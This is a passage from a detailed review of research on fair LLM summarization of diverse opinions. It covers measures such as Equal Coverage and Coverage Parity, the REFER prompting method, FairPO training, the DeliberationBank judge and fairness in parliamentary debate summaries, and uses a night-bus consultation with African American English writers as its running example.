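In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate how much of such a summary comes from each group. Their simplest method credits each word in the summary to every group whose contributions contain it, then converts the credits into shares. It matches single words because in over 80% of cases the summary and the source had no two-word or three-word sequence in common.

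Two other methods compare meaning. They split the source by group and score the summary against each group's text with BERTScore or BARTScore. A formula called softmax converts the scores s into shares:

share of group k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T), summed over all groups j

T controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the shares. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1, which agreed best with human judgments. Scores of −3.0 and −3.1 then become shares of 73% and 27%.

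They use the shares in two main measures. The Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries in which at least one group gets less than 80% of its share of the source. The Unfair Error Rate shows how large the shortfalls are. With r groups, it is:

error = (1/r) Σ max(0, share in source − share in summary)

Suppose two groups each wrote half of the source, but the summary is 70% from one and 30% from the other. The summary is unfair because the second group needs at least 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Measured against each group's 50% share of the source, the shortfalls are 0 and 0.20, which average to an error of 0.10. A 60 to 40 split would just pass this test, but it would fail the no adverse impact rule, which compares the groups with each other, because 40 is only 67% of 60.

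These measures calculate a group's share of the source from its word count, not its number of members, so a dialect group whose members write briefly is entitled to less of the summary. If ten AAE posts average 8 words and ten other posts average 11, as in the Twitter data of Keswani and Celis, the AAE writers' fair share is 42%, although they wrote half of the posts.

Word matching also favours writers whose wording resembles the summary's. Suppose one person writes "bus stay late", using the AAE "stay" for something that keeps happening, and another writes "the bus is always late". The summary repeats the second comment word for word. All five of its words match that comment, but only "bus" and "late" match the first, so the AAE writer's share is 2/7, or 29%. That writer supplied three of the eight source words, or 37.5%, and needs a share of at least 30%. The summary fails the test even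 though it reports both complaints correctly.

The unfair rate also depends heavily on how it is measured. For GPT-3.5's summaries of Claritin tweets, the unfair rate was 51% with word matching, 68% with BERTScore and 74% with BARTScore. Human annotators who split a small sample of the summaries into single facts and traced each fact to its source found 82% unfair. When they rated the fairness of the summaries directly, the figure was 45%.

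### Temperature, length and stated percentages

Zhang and colleagues tested nine LLMs from 2023 on six datasets of tweets, reviews, court arguments and public debates. GPT-4 was not clearly fairer than GPT-3.5. Averaged over the three methods, 66% of GPT-4's summaries were unfair for Claritin tweets, 75% for Amazon reviews and 97% for Supreme Court arguments. The court transcripts have up to ten speakers, and a summary counts as unfair if any one of them gets less than 80% of their share, which helps explain the 97%. GPT-4's average error on these transcripts was less than half its average error on the Claritin tweets. Human-written summaries did worse than GPT-3.5's. With word matching, 95% of the human-written Amazon summaries were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's.

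The researchers then tried three remedies on GPT-3.5. One was to raise the temperature setting, which makes the model choose less probable words more often. Both unfairness measures fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. But in a small human evaluation, coherence ratings also fell, from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5, and readability ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1.

Another approach was to set the summary's length. Three-sentence summaries were the fairest and one-sentence summaries the least fair. The three-sentence summaries were also rated slightly more readable and coherent than summaries of unrestricted length. Annotators found factual errors in 55% of the three-sentence summaries and 40% of the unrestricted ones, but with so few summaries that difference could be chance.

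The remaining remedy was to add what the paper calls a definition of fairness to the prompt. For Claritin, this definition includes the percentages of reviews written by men and by women, and an instruction to give men's reviews the same percentage of the summary's length as they make up of the input. But the tweets weren't labeled by gender, so GPT-3.5 had to divide the space without knowing a writer's gender unless the tweet revealed it.

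The table shows the unfair rates with word matching, before and after this addition.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | Llama 2 13B, before | Llama 2 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 51.11% | 47.48% | 47.04% | 45.26% |
| Yelp | 21.80% | 21.73% | 21.80% | 23.13% |
| US election | 72.67% | 67.04% | 60.07% | 68.44% |

Zhang and colleagues call the improvement for GPT-3.5 significant. It amounts to 49 of 1,350 summaries on the Claritin dataset and one of 1,500 on the Yelp dataset. Llama 2 got worse on two of the three datasets, and some of its summaries included remarks about how fair they would be.

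The Claritin gain was also uneven. GPT-3.5's average error fell from 7.53 to 7.18 percentage points, but another score, which measures how unequally the shortfalls affect the groups, rose from 0.17 to 0.98. With two groups, that score is half the difference between their average shortfalls, so the shortfalls must have been about 7.7 and 7.4 points before the change and 8.2 and 6.2 after it. One gender ended up with a larger shortfall than either had before, though the paper doesn't report which.

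A passing score can mean little, as one of the paper's own examples of success shows. For one set of Claritin tweets, GPT-3.5's original summary mentioned negative side effects and failed the test. The summary written with the added instruction passed, but it left out the side effects and described the drug as effective.

### REFER: counting opinions before writing

Someone has to know the percentages to state them in the prompt. REFER, a method by Huang and colleagues, has the language model count the opinions itself. The multi-model version of REFER checks and revises summaries.

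The idea comes from psychological research by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, which found that people reason better about counts than about percentages. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 80% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Few people can tell from these percentages how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Counts make this easier. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 8 of the 107 people who test positive have the disease. Warning people against overconfidence, by contrast, has little or no effect.

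REFER's basic prompt first asks the model to determine how many of the reviews fall into each category, such as positive and negative. It then asks for "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions". If six of eight reviews are positive, "balanced" could mean giving both sides equal space, which would conflict with reflecting their frequency.

Three variants put a short phrase before this prompt: "be fair with your output", "You are an unbiased person" or "Let's think step by step". Huang and colleagues compared each variant with a prompt that had the same phrase but no counting. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The inputs were 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 election tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between two sides, and in the rest one side or the other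 had 75%.

To measure fairness, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini split each summary into statements that each express one opinion. A classifier labeled each statement, and the researchers compared the distribution of labels with the source's. The table shows the resulting error (lower is better) for the step-by-step prompt, without and with counting.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
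|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, evenly split | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| Reviews, 75% positive | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.12 |
| Reviews, 75% negative | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Tweets, evenly split | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.39 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
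| Tweets, 75% Republican | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| Tweets, 75% Democratic | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Counting reduced the error for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every kind of input, but most of the gains were small compared with the error that remained. All five models did far worse when most reviews were negative than when most were positive, and far worse with mostly Republican tweets than with mostly Democratic ones. Counting did not remove either pattern. Both patterns suggest that the summaries leaned positive and Democratic, unless the classifier itself leaned that way.

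Llama 3 8B usually got worse. In an example from the paper, it gave a general verdict without the count, while the 70B model began with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." A count in the summary shows readers how opinion was divided even if the rest of the text is lopsided, but it may mislead them if it is wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the models counted correctly. A prompt that supplied the true counts produced the fairest summaries, so the models' own counts were probably one source of error.

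### Doubts about the evidence for REFER

Huang and colleagues also used the measures of Zhang and colleagues, with BARTScore, but the scores hardly vary on the election tweets. With the plain prompt, all five models have an unfair rate between 66.4% and 66.7%. Two thirds of the inputs had a 75% majority. If the method estimated every summary to be half Republican and half Democratic, it would pass all the evenly split inputs and fail all the others, for a rate of 66.7%. The average error would be 8.3 percentage points, close to the reported 8.6 to 8.8.

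BARTScore probably couldn't identify which side a summary's content came from. If the models had instead written evenly divided summaries whatever the input, the classifier should have measured almost no error on the evenly split tweets, but it measured errors of 0.33 to 0.39.

The two approaches can even give opposite results on whether a prompt makes summaries fairer. With the basic REFER prompt and inputs that had a 75% majority, the classifier-based error fell in 15 of 20 combinations of model and input, but the BARTScore measure of how unequally the shortfalls affect the groups rose in 19 and stayed the same in one.

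The study doesn't test whether counts work better than percentages either, because none of its prompts uses percentages. Counting may help simply because it makes the model go through all the reviews before writing. Huang and colleagues treat the comparison with human reasoning as an analogy, not an explanation of what happens inside a model. They report no scores for summary quality, so it is unknown whether the method lowers it.

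REFER doesn't need the true distribution of opinions, but someone still has to choose the categories. If a city asks how many comments are for and against ending the night bus, the count will group people who would rather spend the money on schools with people who complain about noise. A comment that asks for a smaller bus may fit neither category. Eight reviews or 30 tweets are much easier to count than thousands of responses. Current models are less likely to skip the counting step than Llama 3 8B was, but their counts for a large consultation still need to be tested.

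### General appeals to fairness

In REFER's comparison prompts, simply asking for fairness had little effect. Adding "be fair with your output" to the basic summarization prompt, without any counting, changed the classifier-based error by at most 0.02 for every model and input. This may be because the request doesn't specify which groups matter or whether they should have equal or proportional space.

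Longer instructions have had uneven effects. In another study, on news summaries, Huang and colleagues tried four fairness prompts on open models. One was an instruction to separate facts from opinions and balance perspectives, and another gave the model the role of an unbiased assistant. A third listed several steps, such as identifying the views of different stakeholders and summarizing one-sided articles in proportion. The fourth included the publisher and political leaning of each article.

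The list of steps gave the most consistent results, but no prompt helped every model on every measure. None had much effect on whether summaries preserved the articles' attitudes towards the people and organizations they named. With the fairness prompts, summaries from all three model families also named slightly fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. Even with the ordinary prompt, summaries by the medium-sized models included only 8% to 10% of these names. In a consultation, a similar loss could remove the name of the street or tenants' group that a complaint was about. Prompts also did not make summaries of parliamentary debates fairer.

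### Instructions about dialect

None of these prompts mentions dialect, and neither does the one Tao and colleagues tried on dialect tweets, which asks the model to use the input evenly. A city that wanted to protect AAE writers could tell the model which comments are in AAE, ask it to judge comments by their content and not their style, or ask it to keep some of the original wording. No published study seems to have compared these instructions for summarization. Research on how LLMs retrieve answers to AAE questions or write AAE doesn't show how these instructions would affect a summary.

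Labeling a comment as AAE might help a model interpret "That bus be full after midnight" as a regular problem. It might also lead the model to write that "AAE speakers want to keep the bus", which turns one person's opinion into a group's. The labels also contain errors. FairGPT's prompt included dialect labels, but GPT-3.5 used them to try to fill a quota and often failed, so the results don't show whether labels help a model interpret dialect.

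The news prompt that labeled each article's political leaning is not a good guide to labeling dialects either, because a dialect label, unlike a political one, doesn't indicate what a text is likely to argue. That prompt reduced summary quality the most of the four, measured by ROUGE overlap with the source articles, but the size of the loss is doubtful. The ROUGE-1 score fell by exactly 0.038 for seven different models in all four orders of the articles, and separate experiments are unlikely to produce such uniform results.

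An instruction to judge content over style doesn't require labels. It can help only if the model would otherwise give a comment less weight because of its spelling or grammar. If the model misunderstands dialect uses of "be" or "stay", telling it to ignore style won't fix that. The instruction may even make the model more likely to replace a writer's words with standard English, since it implies that wording is unimportant.

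A request to keep original wording is the easiest to check, because software can search the comments for each quotation. If the model changes "That bus be full" to "That bus is full", an exact search will reveal it. But a summary could take its arguments from comments in standard English and quote AAE writers only to make the text livelier. The search would miss this imbalance because every quotation would be accurate.

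A fair test would vary the dialect while keeping the opinions the same. Researchers could take ten comments for keeping the night bus and ten against, and have native speakers of AAE prepare two versions of the set. In the first, the comments for keeping the bus would be in AAE and the others in standard English. The second would switch the dialects. A model would summarize both versions under each instruction, with the comments in several random orders. If an argument appeared in the summaries less often when it was written in AAE, the dialect would be the likely cause. People would have to list the arguments in each summary, because word matching would undercount AAE arguments that the model restated in standard English.

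## FairPO: training a language model to cover groups evenly

Prompting leaves a model unchanged, but researchers with access to its parameters can train it to write more balanced summaries. To do this, they need a score that separates better summaries from worse ones. In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified two faults in existing scores and proposed new scores. Three of the four researchers then used these to build FairPO, a training method.

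### Consistent bias and chance imbalance

Most studies score the balance of each summary and average the results. This average measures summary-level fairness, the balance within one summary. Like the average representation gap, it doesn't show whether the same group is underrepresented every time, so it doesn't measure corpus-level fairness, which requires that no group be consistently overrepresented or underrepresented across many summaries.

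The other fault is repetition. Suppose two thirds of a product's reviews praise the same two features, while the rest complain about many different things. Two thirds of a proportional summary must then be praise, so the summary has to repeat the praise or leave out complaints. Yet a short sentence such as "most reviewers like the sound and the price" could represent all the positive reviews.

Li and colleagues therefore measure how many contributions support each point. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into statements that each contain one fact. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then estimates the probability that each contribution supports each statement. A contribution's coverage is its average probability over all the statements, and a group's coverage is the average coverage of its contributions.

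Equal Coverage (EC) measures summary-level fairness. With K groups, it is:

EC = (1/K) Σ |coverage of group k − coverage of all contributions|, summed over the groups

Coverage Parity (CP) measures corpus-level fairness. For every contribution in every input, it takes the difference c between that contribution's coverage and the average coverage in the same input. It then averages these differences for each group:

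CP = (1/K) Σ |average c of all contributions from group k|, summed over the groups

Zero is the ideal for both. In this invented example, two tools each summarize four consultations of the same size, and half the comments in each consultation are in AAE.

| Consultation | Tool 1: AAE coverage | Tool 1: other coverage | Tool 2: AAE coverage | Tool 2: other coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
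| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Average coverage is always 0.3 and each group is 0.1 away from it, so all eight summaries have an EC of 0.1. With Tool 1, the AAE comments are 0.1 below average every time, which gives a CP of 0.1. With Tool 2, the differences cancel out across consultations and CP is zero. Tool 2 still covers the AAE comments less than average in the first and third consultations, so a city that publishes a single summary should look at EC first.

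Equal Coverage also addresses Dash and colleagues' objection to quotas. Suppose again that everyone in group A holds one opinion, while group B, which is the same size, is split evenly among eight others. A summary that states each of the nine opinions once has a perfect EC, because every comment supports exactly one statement.

But EC has its own weakness, because it depends on how much the summary covers overall. If Tool 1's coverage fell to 0.1 for AAE comments and 0.2 for the others, its EC would halve, although AAE writers would still get half as much coverage as everyone else. A summary that no comment supports would have a perfect score, because coverage would be zero for every group.

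### How well the measures match human judgment

Li and colleagues compared EC with a measure of proportional representation on 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures disagreed. Three annotators judged whether each summary leaned negative, leaned positive or was fair. Their judgments were closer to EC for 17 summaries and to the other measure for eight. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but 25 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The annotators also checked which of the reviews' opinions each summary contained, a procedure closer to EC than to counting shares of text.

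In 95% of 5,000 random resamples, Coverage Parity agreed with the annotators about which side the summaries favoured, compared with 5% for an earlier measure. Resampling adds no new judgments, so these percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

Which LLM looks fairest can also depend on the entailment model used to measure CP. Li and colleagues ranked the same LLMs by CP with three different entailment models. For Amazon reviews, the rankings correlated at 0.73 or higher. For tweets with political labels, the ranking from the entailment model used for the main results had almost no correlation with the other two (−0.13 and 0.01).

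### What language models favour

Li and colleagues applied the measures to 13 LLMs from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. All 13 covered negative Amazon reviews best. In tweets, they favoured left-leaning posts and posts that supported the person or policy under discussion. In news, most favoured right-leaning articles, and all favoured articles that disputed a claim over those that supported it. A model's bias on one kind of text therefore does not reliably predict its bias on another.

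Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B resemble the tools in the example. On Amazon reviews, they had almost the same EC (0.074 and 0.075), but Llama's CP was only 0.008, while Gemma's was 0.021.

Despite its low figure, Llama gave less coverage than average to whichever sentiment was in the minority. The shortfall was 0.034 for positive reviews when most were negative, and 0.049 for negative reviews when most were positive. The test contained equal numbers of inputs dominated by each sentiment, so these shortfalls largely cancelled out. Almost all the models favoured the majority in this way. Coverage Parity can therefore miss a consistent bias against minority views when different groups are in the minority in different inputs. Comparing coverage of majority and minority views would reveal this bias.

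Li and colleagues also built summaries from randomly chosen sentences. On all five datasets, the EC of these summaries was as low as or lower than that of every LLM. On the tweets about people and policies, it was 0.013, compared with 0.025 for the best LLM. Random selection isn't necessarily fairer, though, because low coverage reduces EC. A sentence from one tweet may be supported only by that tweet, so overall coverage is low.

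Li and colleagues found that larger models were usually fairer than smaller ones from the same family. In Huang and colleagues' study of political news, however, medium-sized models were often fairer than the largest. The two studies used different models and measures, but neither supports simply waiting for bigger models to solve the problem. Both found that models tended to underrepresent the political centre, Li and colleagues in tweets and Huang and colleagues in news.

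### How FairPO builds its training pairs

Preference training gives a model pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts it to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. FairPO is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which does this without training a separate model to score answers.

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, create the pairs by changing the input. The model first summarizes a complete set of contributions, and FairPO finds which group the summary covers best and which it covers worst. It then removes 10% of the set, chosen at random from the best-covered group, and has the model write a second summary. For a third summary, it restores these contributions and removes the same number from the worst-covered group. The summary with the lowest EC becomes the better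 one in the pair, and the summary with the highest EC the worse one.

Suppose that, of 30 comments on the night bus, 20 support keeping it and ten support ending it, and the model's summary favours the first group. FairPO would remove three comments for keeping the bus and ask for a new summary, which would probably cover the other side more. It would also ask for a summary with three comments for ending the bus removed instead, which would probably make the imbalance worse. These two new summaries would likely form the pair. Asking for three summaries of the same input might produce three with a similar imbalance.

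DPO measures how well the model already separates a pair with a margin m:

m = β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))]

Here p is the probability the model now gives a summary, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. A pair with a larger m affects the model less, so training concentrates on pairs the model still confuses.

Pairs chosen by EC alone improve single summaries but don't directly target a consistent tilt. FairPO therefore gives each summary a weight. For every group, it tracks the average size of recent over-coverage (O) and under-coverage (U), counting older training steps less. The weight of a better summary for one group is:

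weight = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

C is positive if this summary over-covers the group and negative if it under-covers the group. The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights vary, and FairPO averages the weights over the groups.

Suppose a group's recent under-coverage is twice its over-coverage, so O/U is 0.5. A better summary that over-covers the group, with C/τ = 1, gets a weight of 2/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33. A better summary that under-covers it, with C/τ = −1, gets 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67. For worse summaries, the formula swaps O and U, so one that under-covers the group gets 1.33 and training pushes the model away from it harder. Once O and U are equal, all weights are 1.

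### Fairness gains

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three datasets. The first has sets of eight Amazon reviews, labeled positive, neutral or negative. The second has sets of 20 tweets, labeled left, centre or right. The third has sets of 30 tweets for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton. The researchers used 1,000 sets from each dataset for training and 300 for testing, and the summaries were about 50 words long.

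The next table shows averages over the three datasets and three training/test splits. The values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. Ordinary DPO uses EC to choose its pairs from three summaries of the unchanged input. OPTune also gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in EC. The prompt comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Llama: EC | Llama: CP | Mistral: EC | Mistral: CP | Gemma: EC | Gemma: CP |
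|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
| Fairness prompt | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
| OPTune | 4.54 | 0.69 | 4.17 | 0.65 | 4.35 | 0.65 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduces CP by 62% to 73% but EC by only 12% to 21%, so it removes most of the consistent tilt but leaves individual summaries almost as uneven as before. That is a large improvement for a company that summarizes thousands of products, but a council that publishes one summary gains much less. FairPO wasn't the best method on every dataset. On the tweets for and against a target, the prompt reduced Llama's CP from 1.41 to 0.29, while FairPO reduced it to 0.66.

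Li and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on one split of the data. Without the changing weights, CP worsened from 0.39 to 0.64 for Llama, from 0.49 to 0.76 for Mistral and from 0.46 to 0.74 for Gemma. When the pairs came from the unchanged input, EC rose by 0.11 to 0.30, but Gemma's CP improved to 0.31. The weights therefore improve corpus-level fairness more clearly than removing contributions does.

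FairPO trains on the same kind of measurement that produces these scores, so a model could improve them by exploiting errors in the entailment model. As a partial check, human annotators compared 30 pairs of Amazon summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and ordinary DPO's fairer in nine. The paper reports a significant difference, but if the 27 decided pairs had been coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The annotators did not compare FairPO with the original models.

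### Effects on quality

To check quality, Li and colleagues had another language model, Prometheus 2, compare summaries from before and after training. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts. With all three base models, FairPO's summaries won more often than they lost on fluency, relevance and factuality, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suffer. The fairness prompt did much worse. With Gemma, its summaries lost on relevance more often than they won, by 51 percentage points.

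The relevance results also make it less likely that FairPO lowered EC mainly by reducing coverage overall. Reporting average coverage alongside EC would show whether it did.

An earlier training method shows why such checks matter. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained Flan-T5, an older model, to write summaries that match the average tone of product reviews on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Rewarding only a match in tone reduced the average difference between summary and reviews from 0.178 to 0.125, but it also lowered ROUGE-1 from 29.2 to 25.2. Adding rewards for preserving content and writing fluently raised ROUGE-1 to 28.4, but the difference in tone rose to 0.153. Human-written summaries had a difference of 0.141.

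Matching the average tone is also a looser goal than covering each group, because a summary could match it with lukewarm remarks that no reviewer made. When Li and colleagues adapted this method to Llama 3.1 without the human-written references it originally used, EC hardly changed (5.14 to 5.07). Training was too unstable for them to use it with Mistral or Gemma.

### When ordinary training adds bias

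Training that ignores fairness can make a model's summaries favor one side. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, trained older models to summarize tweets and tested them on the election tweets of Dash and colleagues. They used a classifier to label each statement in the summaries as left or right. When the input was evenly split, BART Large's summaries were about 52% left-leaning before fine-tuning and 79% after standard fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters.

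Adapter tuning, which changes only small added layers, limited the left-leaning share to about 55% and scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 (32.0, compared with 31.2). With T5 Small, however, it produced a larger left-leaning share, about 85% compared with 69%. The advantage also depended on varied training data. When BART Large was trained only on tweets about COVID-19, its summaries were about 62% left-leaning with adapter tuning and 57% with standard fine-tuning.

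A city that trained a model on its own past summaries could therefore introduce a bias even if those summaries were well written. FairPO used LoRA, which, like adapter tuning, trains a small number of added parameters, so the results don't show how FairPO would work with standard fine-tuning.

### Later training methods

Newer work trains models to include more points or perspectives instead of balancing labeled groups. Ri and colleagues chose the best of several summaries of one political side's arguments, then used those choices as training pairs. Human annotators found that the average summary covered 1.72 main points, up from 1.34, and contained 0.62 unsupported points, down from 0.77. The trained model still omitted 2.5 points on average.

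*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small model to list the main perspectives on a question and then summarize them. Rewarding the model for perspectives that differed from one another made them more diverse. Without this reward, the answers kept getting longer during training. A similar reward might help a consultation summary include more distinct objections, but it wouldn't show whether AAE writers' objections were among them.

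### Labels in training and in use

FairPO's group labels describe sentiment, political leaning or stance, and none describes dialect, so the results concern views rather than the people who hold them. Training requires a label for every contribution, because FairPO uses the labels to choose which group to remove contributions from and to measure how well each group was covered. Once trained, the model needs only the text, which is an advantage over quotas, but checking the balance of a new summary still requires labels.

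A model without group labels can treat groups differently only if it can recognize something about them in the text. That is possible for dialect but often not for gender. Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of text and left training across several domains to future work. A model that has learned to balance positive and negative reviews may not improve coverage of AAE.

Researchers could build a training set from TwitterAAE, but its labels come from the statistical model of Blodgett and colleagues, and FairPO would learn from that model's errors. The entailment model could also misjudge AAE comments. For example, "That bus be full after midnight" supports the statement that the bus is regularly crowded at night. If the entailment model misses this, the comment counts as uncovered even though the summary includes its point. FairPO would then favour summaries whose points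 the entailment model can find in AAE comments, perhaps because those comments are closest to standard English. Native speakers of AAE should therefore check a sample of the entailment model's judgments before training.

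## Summaries of deliberations and parliamentary debates

FairPO's inputs were sets of 8 to 30 reviews or tweets. Two studies from 2025 used language models to summarize material closer to a consultation. One used up to 1,000 written opinions on public questions, and the other used debates in the European Parliament.

### DeliberationBank and its judge

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States ten questions, with 300 people answering each. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how to change tipping. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of the answers.

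Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one question, rated a summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary. They judged representativeness (how well the summary covered their perspective), informativeness, neutrality and policy approval (whether policymakers should use it).

The researchers then trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgments. It reads the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns a score for each of the four qualities. Ratings and comparisons share a scale from −1 to 7, which the researchers converted to 0 to 1, so a rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. To evaluate a new summary, the judge scores it against every opinion in the input, and the researchers average the scores.

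On judgments held back from training, the trained judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.38 for policy approval and 0.44 to 0.49 for the other qualities. The best general-purpose model tested as a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average correlation of about 0.20. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. On two topics outside the training data, phones in schools and flexible working, the trained judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. A city would need ratings on its own topic before relying on such a judge.

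The judge ranks models better than it predicts individual ratings. For the five models that people had rated, its ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representativeness. But with only five models, a random ranking would match or beat the representativeness correlation about 18% of the time.

The training data also has a weakness, because the people who rated the summaries had not contributed to them. A rater with an unusual opinion might have given a low rating to a summary that covered its input perfectly. The judge learned from these ratings but then scored opinions that were in the input.

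### Eighteen models, and more opinions

The researchers used the judge to compare 18 language models. GPT-5 mini had the highest average score (0.622), followed by GPT-5 (0.617) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.615). The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had the lowest (0.550). On the original rating scale, the averages range from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 5. The judge's scores match people's ratings only loosely, so the order of the leading models means little.

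Scores rose as the input grew from ten opinions to about 100, then stayed roughly level up to the maximum of 300. The researchers conclude that the models don't make use of larger inputs. The scores could also have levelled off because 100 randomly chosen opinions may already contain most of the common views. A rare view among the next 200 would hardly change an average over all opinions, whether or not the summary included it. The early rise is also odd, since ten opinions should be easier to cover than 100. The judge may give higher scores to the kind of summary that models write for larger inputs.

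The researchers tested for order effects by having GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B summarize 500 and 1,000 comments on each of two questions. They averaged representativeness scores for every 20 positions in the input and found no consistent trend. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists order bias among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence of sensitivity to order.

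The test can't show whether a model skipped particular comments. If 40 people throughout the file complain that tariffs raise prices, one sentence about prices in the summary gives all 40 comments a high score, even if the model took the complaint from the first page.

### Two kinds of minority opinion

To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new answers to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined minorities in two ways, one of which counted people who said, when asked, that their opinion differed from that of most people in the US.

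The other method used software to find unusual answers. The software turned each answer into an embedding and measured how densely other answers surrounded it. An answer's outlier score is the average density around its 20 nearest neighbours divided by the density around the answer itself. A score of 2 means the density around the neighbours is, on average, twice the density around the answer. For tariffs, the software compared answers only with others that took the same side, and for AI only with others on the same topic. The answers with the highest 10% of scores counted as minority opinions.

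| Minority | Question | Loss in representativeness | Loss on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said they differed | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| People who said they differed | AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual answers | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual answers | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Across all ten original questions, unusual answers lost 0.036 on average, and the loss was similar for all the models. Randomly chosen groups of the same size lost only 0.001, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference might come from the judge, if it gives lower scores to answers unlike those in its training data. People would have to check a sample of the summaries to rule this out.

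Of the people who met at least one of the two definitions, fewer than 10% met both. For example, one person who felt in the minority wrote only that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do, which many others also wrote. Another person gave an unusual answer, praising tariffs for restarting conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority.

Neither definition identifies the smaller side of a debate. The software looked for unusual reasoning within each side, so it could class a supporter of the more popular position as a minority. The results therefore don't show how much coverage the losing side of a consultation would get.

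### Leaving a speaker out or getting them wrong

A summary of a parliamentary debate should also make clear who said what, which ordinary quality scores barely measure. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* uses an invented debate to show this problem, with three people discussing whether to spend office money on doughnuts. The table compares BERTScore for the whole summary with the study's own measure, which calculates BERTScore separately for each speaker.

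| Summary | Whole summary | Speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Two speakers' positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One speaker left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The summary that swaps two people's positions gets a higher ordinary score than the accurate paraphrase. The accurate paraphrase scores higher on the new measure, but only slightly.

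To calculate recall and precision, a language model reads only the summary and extracts everything it attributes to a given speaker. The researchers then compare this extract with the original speech. Low recall means the summary left out parts of the speech, and low precision means it misreported the speaker. If a summary doesn't mention a speaker, recall is 0 and precision is 1, because the summary attributes nothing false to them. Three experts checked the extracts for 30 speakers, and 96% of their verdicts were positive.

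Like ROUGE, precision can still miss a reversed position. Omissions are easier to detect.

### Summarizing each speech first

The study covers 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006. It is limited to these years because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations. The researchers tested five models and four methods.

In the plain version, the model summarizes the whole debate in one pass. Another version adds an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. In the other two, which are hierarchical, the model first summarizes each speech separately, using a form with fields for the issue, position, argument, proposal and a few quotations.

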